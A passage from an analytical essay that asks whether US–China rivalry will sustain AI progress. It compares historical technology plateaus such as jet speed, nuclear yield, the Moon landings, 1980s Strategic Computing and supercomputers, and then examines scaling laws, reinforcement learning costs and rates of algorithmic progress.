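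If the estimate is right, Chinese developers can stay close to the frontier much more easily than they can push it forward. They would keep American companies under pressure, but if American progress stalled, they would soon run out of better models to learn from and have to find the next advance themselves, with far less computing power.

### Is it a race?

Anthropic makes one of the most complete arguments that the competition is real. It says that whoever first builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws can use it to break into a rival's systems before the rival has a similar model. China's military already uses commercial models, including some from DeepSeek, to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly through tighter controls on chips and distillation. Those policies would also hurt Anthropic's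 Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution.

Even so, Anthropic warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also objects in Foreign Affairs to the Action Plan's picture of a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the method largely secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

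Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and know-how that rivals can't easily copy. America's lead in AI therefore looks more durable in chips than in models. American companies have to keep improving their models to stay ahead, much as countries have to keep improving their fighter jets.

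Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fear of China depends less on the size of the gap than one might expect. Qian finds that the evidence for Chinese advantages is often weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Yet when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

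A country that feels safe in its lead can relax. If Qian is right, American leaders won't feel safe even as their country's lead grows, so fear could last longer than the models of racing predict. The premise about leaders' beliefs is quite well supported, but there is less support for the premise that rivalry keeps the inputs growing.

### What if the rivalry disappeared?

If the United States and China settled their differences tomorrow and neither feared the other's AI, American companies would still compete with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have customers paying them at a rate of over $100 billion a year, and Google and Meta would still risk losing users to them. Tullock's contest gives a rough idea of how little total spending can fall when one rival leaves. Five equal rivals for a prize worth 100 spend 80 in total, and if one of them leaves, the other four still spend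 75.

The money also comes mostly from business. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, on a Turkish financial site, reports that the four large companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash. As a group, they could have paid for all of the investment without borrowing or government help, though with almost nothing left over. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a race policy "development would not stall", because normal competition would continue.

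Rivalry contributes more to AI progress than its share of the funding suggests. Fear of China helps companies win permits for data centres and resist regulation, which costs the government little. It also makes a deliberate slowdown harder. Amodei says that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Without that fear, local opposition and safety rules might hold back American development more than they do now.

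Chinese developers, however, would probably have more computing power if the rivalry ended. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Rivalry between states currently keeps many such chips out of China, so it can reduce the inputs to AI progress as well as increase them.

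Rivalry might matter most if investors lost patience. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter 2026 reports, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If they cut their investment by just a tenth, spending would fall by about $73 billion a year, well over twice the Pentagon's request for AI supercomputers. Washington could afford to replace that if it were frightened enough, since the administration has proposed $1.5 trillion for defence. But nothing it has done so far comes close to that scale.

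AI could therefore keep improving for years even if rivalry between states contributes little, because companies expect to make money from it. The forecast would then be right, but for a different reason. A lasting fall in what customers will pay for AI could stop spending from growing, even if the two governments still feared each other as much as before.

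## What happened to earlier technologies that states competed over?

The United States and the Soviet Union competed over aircraft, bombs, missiles and spaceflight for more than forty years, and several governments have competed over computers. Several of these technologies levelled off, for different reasons, while states were still competing over them, so rivalry alone is not enough to keep a technology advancing.

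### Faster aircraft

In November 1945 a British Gloster Meteor set an official air speed record of 976 km/h. Twenty years later an American YF-12 reached 3,332 km/h, more than three times as fast. Over the next eleven years the record rose by only 6%, to the 3,530 km/h set in July 1976 by the YF-12's close relative, the SR-71 spy plane, and no jet has officially flown faster since.

Part of the reason is heat. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft reaches a temperature of roughly

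T(1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula then gives 117 °C at Mach 2, 334 °C at Mach 3 and 638 °C at Mach 4. Aluminium can cope with Mach 2, but the SR-71 flew at just over Mach 3 and needed titanium. Going faster was difficult and expensive, though possible. The rocket-powered X-15 passed Mach 6 in the 1960s after a bomber had carried it into the air.

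Air forces also stopped wanting more speed. By 1960 Soviet missiles could hit high-flying aircraft, and ballistic missiles could reach a target much sooner than any bomber. President Kennedy gave up plans for a fleet of Mach 3 bombers in 1961. Satellites later took over much of the SR-71's work. The F-35, a modern American fighter, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, while the Phantom of the early 1960s could exceed Mach 2. The F-35's designers put their effort into sensors and making it hard to see on radar.

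Governments competed over supersonic airliners too. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, the Soviet Union built the Tu-144, and the United States paid Boeing to design a larger aircraft until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Concorde entered service in 1976 and carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. National prestige was enough to get these aircraft built, but airlines still had to fill the seats. After Concorde's last commercial flight in 2003, all airliners in service flew slower than sound.

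### Bigger bombs and better aim

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, released about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb equal to 50 million tonnes, or 50 megatons. The largest yield had grown 2,500-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 17 months. Bombs that only split heavy atoms never got much beyond half a megaton, and larger yields needed a new idea, the fusion of hydrogen.

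Nobody has tested a bomb bigger than the Soviet Union's 50-megaton one, although its designers had planned for 100 megatons and halved the yield to reduce fallout. Most American and Russian warheads today are below one megaton. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, but military planners had little use for bigger bombs anyway. The distance at which a blast flattens buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with 2,500 times the energy flattens buildings only about 14 times as far away. The 50-megaton bomb also weighed about 27 tonnes, far too much for the missiles then in service.

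Missile accuracy kept improving. Engineers measure it by the radius within which half the warheads land. For American land-based missiles, that radius shrank from roughly 2 km in the early 1960s to about 100 metres in the mid-1980s. Against a small, hardened target such as a missile silo, halving the radius has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. A twentyfold improvement in accuracy was therefore equivalent to an 8,000-fold increase in yield, more than the whole rise between 1945 and 1961. Tracking yields alone would miss this progress, because nuclear weapons became much better at what planners wanted them for after yields stopped rising in 1961.

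### The race to the Moon

NASA's share of US federal spending rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4.4% in 1966. By 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, it had fallen to 2.3% because NASA had already paid for most of the development. It fell to about 1% by 1975 and has been below 0.5% in recent years. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since.

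The Cold War lasted for nearly two more decades, so the end of rivalry can't explain the decline. Only the contest to reach the Moon had ended. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches, and the United States had already won the prestige of being first. In terms of Tullock's contest, a seventh landing would have added very little to the prize.

The race to the Moon has partly resumed. NASA's Artemis II mission launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to make the trip since the Apollo programme (Lada 2026, *When will NASA launch Artemis III*). Artemis III will practise docking in Earth orbit in 2027. NASA then plans a landing in 2028, and China aims for one before 2030. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wants the agency to recover the urgency of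 the 1960s. An American space expert quoted in NDTV's *NASA Artemis-II Success Sharpens Focus On China's 2030 Crewed Landing Goal* considers China's date very plausible. Rivalry may well have helped to restart the effort, but even if NASA keeps to its schedule, 56 years will have passed between crewed landings.

### Two governments try to build intelligent machines

Japan and the United States competed over AI itself in the 1980s. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that reasoned with logical rules and used many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, over ten years. The project employed about 100 young engineers.

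The United States responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, traces it partly to the Japanese announcement, which many members of Congress found more alarming than the Soviet threat. President Reagan was also increasing military research to compete with the Soviet Union. DARPA could therefore draw on both rivalries for support, and it spent just over $1 billion on the programme in a decade.

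Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow faster computers, capable of ten billion instructions a second. These would run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason. At the top were three military applications. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them as an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. DARPA wanted to advance all the layers together, and the plan depended on each of them working.

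By Roland and Shiman's account, the results were mixed:

| Part of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program for most tasks |
| Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists | Useful for some planning tasks, but no general system emerged |
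| Computer vision | Could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture |
| Navy battle management | Produced two useful systems |
| Pilot's assistant and robotic land vehicle | Cancelled, though the pilot's assistant left some useful parts |

One of the applications DARPA added during the programme, software that planned the loading of military supplies, reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. But the programme never produced the general machine intelligence it had promised.

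Funding for that goal ended in stages. A law to reduce the federal deficit led to cuts in the mid-1980s. Reagan protected his missile defence programme, so programmes such as Strategic Computing were cut more. Competition with the Soviet Union, which had helped to fund AI research, was now diverting money from it. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and withdrew support from work that was making little progress, including expert systems. The agency then turned to faster computers for scientific problems. Strategic Computing ended quietly on 30 June 1993.

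The government kept funding computing, but it moved the money from a goal where progress had stalled to one where the machines kept improving. For 1992, the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies, $149 million more than the year before.

Americans were also still worried about Japan. In 1990 the Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after he used agency money to support an American company that was considering Japanese investors. His critics saw that support as government meddling in the market. The administration knew that many people thought Japan was beating American industry, but it still refused to respond by choosing companies to back.

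Japan's project also fell short. Wolfgang Bibel, a German AI researcher, wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) that its economic impact was "probably close to zero", though he expected this to change in the long run and thought it unfair to judge basic research that way. He praised the speed the project gained by using many processors. The project also trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a New York Times report that Watkins summarises. But the AI systems that later succeeded learned from data and owed little to the project's logic-based approach. Roland and Shiman found that the American lead over Japan in AI had grown by the end.

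Strategic Computing did not produce intelligent machines, though a similar effort had got people to the Moon. Roland and Shiman point out that a government can plan a system like the Apollo spacecraft if all the parts exist or are within reach, and can put more money into any part that lags. The parts of Strategic Computing still had to be invented, and no one could plan when that would happen. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book on Gwern.net, likewise concludes that it was too early for many of the goals.

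Strategic Computing also lacked computing power. One Nvidia H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, roughly 100,000 times the programme's target speed for a whole machine. Neural network research was briefly part of the programme in the late 1980s. Even if DARPA had backed it heavily, the computers of the time could not have trained anything like a modern model.

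Spending on the 1980s contest was tiny by current standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together are spending about $2 billion a day in 2026, enough to match the programme's entire budget, adjusted for inflation, in less than two days. A much larger effort might have found the missing ideas sooner. But more money would probably have gone first to the approaches each government had already chosen, which experts considered promising.

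### Faster supercomputers

Governments use supercomputers, which combine many thousands of processors, for weather forecasts, science and weapons design. Twice a year since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest using Linpack, a test of how quickly a machine solves an enormous set of equations. One petaflop/s is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and one exaflop/s is 10<sup>18</sup>.

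The computers on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers had a total performance of 0.00117 petaflop/s, according to Simon's *Exponential Technologies* (2025). By June 2013 the list's total had reached 223 petaflop/s, an average growth of 84% a year over twenty years. It grew only 23% the next year, according to TOP500's *Chinas Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot* (2014). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the total for November 2026 as 19,570 petaflop/s, so it has grown by an average of about 40% a year since June 2013. If it had kept growing at 84% a year, it would now be roughly 40 times larger.

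Performance is still growing exponentially, but more slowly. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also finds a clear break in 2013 and concludes that growth since then has matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. An article on the TOP500 site concluded that growth had fallen below Moore's law. Both can be right, because some people state the law as doubling every two years, or 41% growth a year, and others as doubling every 18 months, or 59%.

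The slowdown came while states were competing. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013, the same month growth slowed. The United States announced a national initiative in 2015 to build machines capable of one exaflop/s, and China, Japan and Europe had similar programmes. Simon cites an estimate of more than 30 such systems, worth over $12 billion. American machines had taken eleven years to go from one teraflop/s in 1997 to one petaflop/s in 2008, a thousandfold increase. The next thousandfold increase took fourteen years, until the American machine Frontier passed one exaflop/s in 2022.

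The Next Platform (2019) reports that Erich Strohmaier, who helps compile the list, blames the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors had let chipmakers raise a processor's clock speed without increasing its power use. Between about 2005 and 2007, transistors became so small that leaking current made faster chips overheat. Chipmakers put more processors on each chip instead, but doubling the number of processors speeds up most programs less than doubling the clock speed would.

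The slowdown appeared first at the bottom of the list. The performance of the last-place machine grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, then by 55%, and from June 2014 to November 2026 by about 28%. Companies own many of the smaller machines, and they bought less when new ones offered less for the money. Growth stayed low long after the economy recovered from the recession that some people blamed at the time.

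State money kept total growth up for another five years but did not remove the cause of the slowdown. Government laboratories own most of the largest machines and have fairly steady budgets. Strohmaier thinks they saved for an extra year or two to buy bigger machines. By 2013 they could no longer put off their purchases that way.

The list is incomplete. China has several machines of about one exaflop/s that it never submitted, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). In 2014, China had 76 systems on the list. It now has only 18, while the United States has 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). But even if China had another 5 exaflop/s in unlisted machines, growth since 2013 would rise only from 40% to 42% a year.

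The ranking's use of Linpack is a more serious problem. Jack Dongarra, who helped to create Linpack, told Data Center Knowledge that it was a good way to measure computers in 1979 but is not so good today. Most scientific programs now spend much of their time moving data, which a newer test called HPCG measures better. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, is five times as fast on Linpack as Japan's Fugaku, which first topped the list in 2020. On HPCG it is only 1.4 times as fast, according to the scores in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Progress on the work that many scientists care about may have slowed much more than the ranking suggests.

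Competition for a ranking may make this worse. In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020) argue that laboratories find it easier to get money for extra operations per second than for memory or networks, even when the extra operations don't make real programs run faster. A government can therefore take first place in the ranking without getting a much more useful machine.

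AI data centres have made the list even less informative. Its total grew by only 4.4% between June and November 2026, and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's compilers as saying that growth has moved to AI data centres, whose owners rarely submit them. The leading AI supercomputers have doubled in performance about every nine months since 2019, because each year their owners used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Some of the gain in speed comes from less precise arithmetic, which suits AI better than most science. Even so, the machines built by companies with customers improved faster than those that governments were racing to build.

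### What stopped each advance?

| Technology | High point or turning point | Did the wider rivalry continue? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed | 3,530 km/h in 1976 | Yes | More speed stopped being useful, and heat made it expensive |
| Supersonic airliners | Mach 2, from 1976 to 2003 | Until about 1990 | Cost |
| Nuclear yield | 50 megatons in 1961 | Yes | More yield stopped being useful |
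| Crewed Moon flight | Landings from 1969 to 1972 | Yes | The United States had won the prize |
| AI in the 1980s | Unmet goals of 1983 | Yes | Missing ideas and too little computing power |
| Supercomputers | Growth halved after 2013 | Yes, with China in place of the Soviet Union | A physical limit on chips |

Rivalry helps most when the obstacle is cost. It can also delay the effects of a physical limit, if buyers can make up for weaker parts by using more of them. It helps least when progress depends on a missing idea. States can pay more people to look for one, but neither Japan nor the United States found a route to general machine intelligence in the 1980s.

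Rivalry can even cause a plateau when more performance stops being useful. A government that wants to beat its rival then has good reason to move money from bigger bombs to better aim. Its weapons improve, but their explosive power, the measure people had been watching, stops rising.

### How much do these cases prove?

Rivalry between states is not enough to prevent a plateau. Aircraft speed and the yield of nuclear weapons both levelled off decades ago, while powerful states still feared one another.

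We can't tell from these cases how often rivalry fails to keep a technology advancing. People remember the Moon landings and Concorde because they ended visibly. Submarines became quieter and spy satellites took sharper pictures for decades during the Cold War, but steady improvement is less memorable. A fair sample would follow every technology that rival states were funding in, say, 1960.

The answer also depends on how broadly we define a technology. Propeller aircraft stopped getting much faster in the 1940s, but jets kept air speeds rising for another thirty years. Almost any particular method levels off eventually, but progress toward a broad goal such as faster computing can continue as new methods replace old ones. AI progress could continue even if the current way of training models stopped working, provided that researchers found a replacement in time, which they failed to do in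 the 1980s.

### Which cases does AI resemble?

Competition over AI looks least like the race to the Moon, because it has no obvious finish line. The comparison would fit better if leaders settled on one goal, such as an AI that surpasses humans at everything, and relaxed once they reached it.

It's less clear whether extra capability will stop being useful in AI, as extra explosive power did in bombs. General ability has far more uses than explosive power, but models may already be good enough for many everyday questions. Governments might then care more about making AI cheap, reliable or easy to fit into a drone than about making it more capable. Progress at the frontier could slow while AI became much more important militarily.

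Concorde shows that high costs can end a technology, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 for a similar reason, on a much smaller scale. But Concorde never had more than two buyers, whereas the leading AI developers already have large revenues. In the 1980s, AI depended much more than it does today on government grants and on hopes for systems that did not yet work. Even with large revenues, progress could still stall for lack of a new idea, since customers may pay a great deal for what current methods do well even if researchers can't overcome the methods' weaknesses.

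Supercomputing is the closest match to AI because both depend on the same kind of chips. For five years after 2008, government laboratories made up for slower improvement in chips by buying bigger machines. AI companies are also buying more chips each year, with much larger budgets. If they could replace their chips with better ones but not add more, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers would grow by about 60% a year instead of 150%.

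## How much more does each further step of AI progress cost?

The effect of computing power growing by 150% a year rather than 60% depends on how much extra computing power improves AI. Researchers have measured this most carefully for pretraining, where they score a model by its average error in predicting the next piece of text, called the pretraining loss.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to the results:

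L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term A/N<sup>α</sup> is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the error due to its limited training text. These errors shrink as N and D grow.

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. It exists because nobody can fully predict what people write. Even a clever reader who sees "My favourite colour is" can't be sure of the next word. The other two terms make up the reducible error.

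In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit and found that the original calculation had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

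Training takes about 6ND operations, so ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. The corrected formula then predicts:

| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Reducible error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

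Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and brings about a third less improvement. Model size and training data also have to grow together. If Chinchilla had stayed the same size but trained on unlimited text, its loss would never have fallen below 1.899.

The lower rows are less certain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extended beyond the models used to fit it. The floor, E, is also uncertain. Chinchilla is 0.23 above it using the original constants and 0.16 above it using the corrected ones.

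Even if we knew E exactly, we would not know where AI progress must stop. E limits how well a model can predict a particular body of text, and predicting text can require a great deal of ability. For example, a model may have to work out a difficult proof to predict its last line.

### Steady progress from fast-growing inputs

If developers split compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible error is proportional to C<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>, where C is training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives this from the scaling law. With the corrected constants, the exponent is about −0.178. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found an exponent of −0.093 in their own, much smaller experiments.

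Suppose the exponent is only −0.05, which is more pessimistic than either. Developers would then have to multiply compute by 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, to halve the reducible error. If compute grows fivefold every year, the reducible error falls by about 8% a year, since 5<sup>−0.05</sup> = 0.923. If compute grows by only 50% a year, the error falls by about 2% a year.

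| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Yearly cut if compute grows fivefold | Yearly cut if compute grows 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1,000,000 times as much | 8% | 2% |
| −0.093 | 1,700 times as much | 14% | 4% |
| −0.178 | 49 times as much | 25% | 7% |

Progress can therefore look steady while the inputs grow enormously. If compute grows fivefold each year for ten years, it increases almost ten million times, and the error falls by the same percentage in the tenth year as in the first. Progress also slows as soon as the growth of compute slows. If compute grows only 1.5 times a year instead of fivefold, the yearly improvement falls to about a quarter of what it was, whatever the exponent.

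According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, while spending on AI hardware has recently grown about 2.5 times a year. If rivalry kept budgets high but didn't raise them every year, growth in computing power would slow to roughly 1.5 times a year.

### Do new ideas get more expensive too?

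Developers also make progress by finding better methods, and economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into technology:

growth rate of A = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Some letters now mean different things. L is research effort and A is the level the technology has reached. The constant δ sets how productive research is overall. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

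Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that a fixed team improves a technology by 10% a year. Once the technology is twice as good, the same team improves it by only 5% a year, and once it is four times as good, by 2.5%. Growth keeps slowing but never stops. To keep growth at 10%, the team has to double in size each time the technology becomes twice as good.

If an alarmed government doubles the team once, growth doubles immediately and then starts to fall again. A single burst of effort, like the one that followed Japan's Fifth Generation announcement, makes some progress happen sooner but doesn't change the long-run trend.

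Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this effect for computer chips and several other technologies in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they measured growth by the steady doubling of the number of transistors that fit into a given area. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that pay rises would not count as extra research.

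*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). If density doubled every two years, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

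Chipmakers had to keep hiring researchers to maintain the same percentage growth in chip density. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder", because after 25 doublings chips were over 30 million times as dense as when they started, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. The objection is fair, but the growth still required more researchers. Chipmakers sustained it for over forty years, so sharply diminishing returns to research can coexist with decades of steady progress if someone keeps paying for more research. AI developers may be able to get some of the extra research effort from AI itself.

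### Are bigger models still better?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance is weakening. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Hooker credits much of the recent progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as training a small model on a larger model's answers or letting a model reason in steps.

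But a model with fewer weights doesn't necessarily take much less compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Falcon has over 22 times as many weights, but the 6ND rule implies that it took only about five times as much training compute. Chinchilla took the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat it because its developers trained it on four times as much text.

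Falcon's remaining fivefold disadvantage supports Hooker's point that methods matter. Compute can still matter too, because a developer can usually apply better methods to a large model as well. Hooker's examples weaken the case for a government trying to win by buying chips alone, but they are also evidence of rapid progress in methods, which makes a plateau less likely.

Hooker also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent", a phrase Dubach quotes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. So a predictable fall in loss might bring a large new ability or no useful one. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, many readers scoffed at a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 that brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Yet according to Forethought's *The Scaling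 Paradox*, its writing was clearly better and showed signs of concepts that GPT-2 had missed.

Small errors add up over a long task, so a slightly more reliable model can be much more useful. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step wrong 2% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises that to 37%, and halving it again to 0.5% raises it to 61%. Each halving may take a great deal of compute, but after two of them a model that usually failed succeeds more often than not. The example assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes, which real systems sometimes do.

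### Benchmark scores against compute and spending

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. At about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points to the score. At 10<sup>26</sup> it added about 3, and beyond 10<sup>27</sup> less than 1.

Shukla drew an S-curve that levels off near 95% and anchored it to just two models. Any curve of that shape must flatten, and no score can pass 100%. Shukla estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times as much compute. That five-point gain halves the number of wrong answers. By the corrected scaling law, halving the reducible error takes 49 times as much compute.

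*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares spending with scores on the original MMLU. Yearly spending on AI rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain in the best score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Counting wrong answers again gives a different result. A rise of 16.1 points from 44% removes 29% of a model's errors, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%.

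El Louadi still has a good point, since spending grew almost fivefold for a similar proportional improvement. Scaling laws predict this. Neither paper shows that the improvement has stopped or is about to stop.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord makes the most worrying case about what these gains cost. He uses charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. They show the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning.

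When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. This estimate fits a later chart, in which scores rose from 26% to 88% as OpenAI increased reinforcement learning 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor o3.

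Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pretraining. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the compute used for pretraining. xAI suggested that it had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had said early that year that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two more years.

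Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow about a million-fold to give a similar boost, an increase that is out of reach. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further growth stopped being cheap.

The million-fold figure is much less certain than the idea that the bargain had to end. It combines several rough conversions, relies heavily on one company's results in one mathematics competition, and assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was in 2025. AI systems have since produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, both of which Genewein and colleagues list among recent results.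 These results are compatible with Ord's one or two further jumps, but they show that capability kept rising well after he wrote.

Users pay for longer reasoning every time they ask a question, and 100 times as much reasoning makes each answer about 100 times as expensive. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times the normal price today would fall to today's normal price in two or three years. Governments might not wait that long, and an intelligence agency could pay thousands of times the normal price for one valuable answer. Rivalry could therefore push the best available performance well beyond what ordinary customers would buy.

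### How quickly do better methods cut the cost?

The scaling-law figures so far assume fixed methods. In reality, developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance, thanks to better algorithms and better data. Estimates of how much less vary widely:

- Gundlach puts the gain from algorithms at about 1.6 times a year for a fixed model size and fixed data, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.
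- *The Price of Progress* estimates about three times a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has a central estimate of about six times.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says several times, possibly ten or more.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 or 60 times, depending on how it averages the data, and expects about 20 times over the following year, with a range from two to 200.

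Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The lowest figure leaves out gains from better data, which the Epoch AI estimate includes. MIRI's figure measures how much less compute it takes to catch up to a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than advancing, partly because developers can train on a stronger model's answers. The price of matching a given level could therefore keep falling quickly for years after the best systems had stopped improving.

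At the frontier, a reasonable middle estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. This is equivalent to tripling compute, so if actual compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. With an exponent of −0.05, the reducible error then falls by 13% a year, rather than the 8% from growth in actual compute alone. If actual compute grew only 1.5-fold a year but methods kept improving threefold, better methods would make up for much of the missing hardware, and the error would still fall by 7% a year.

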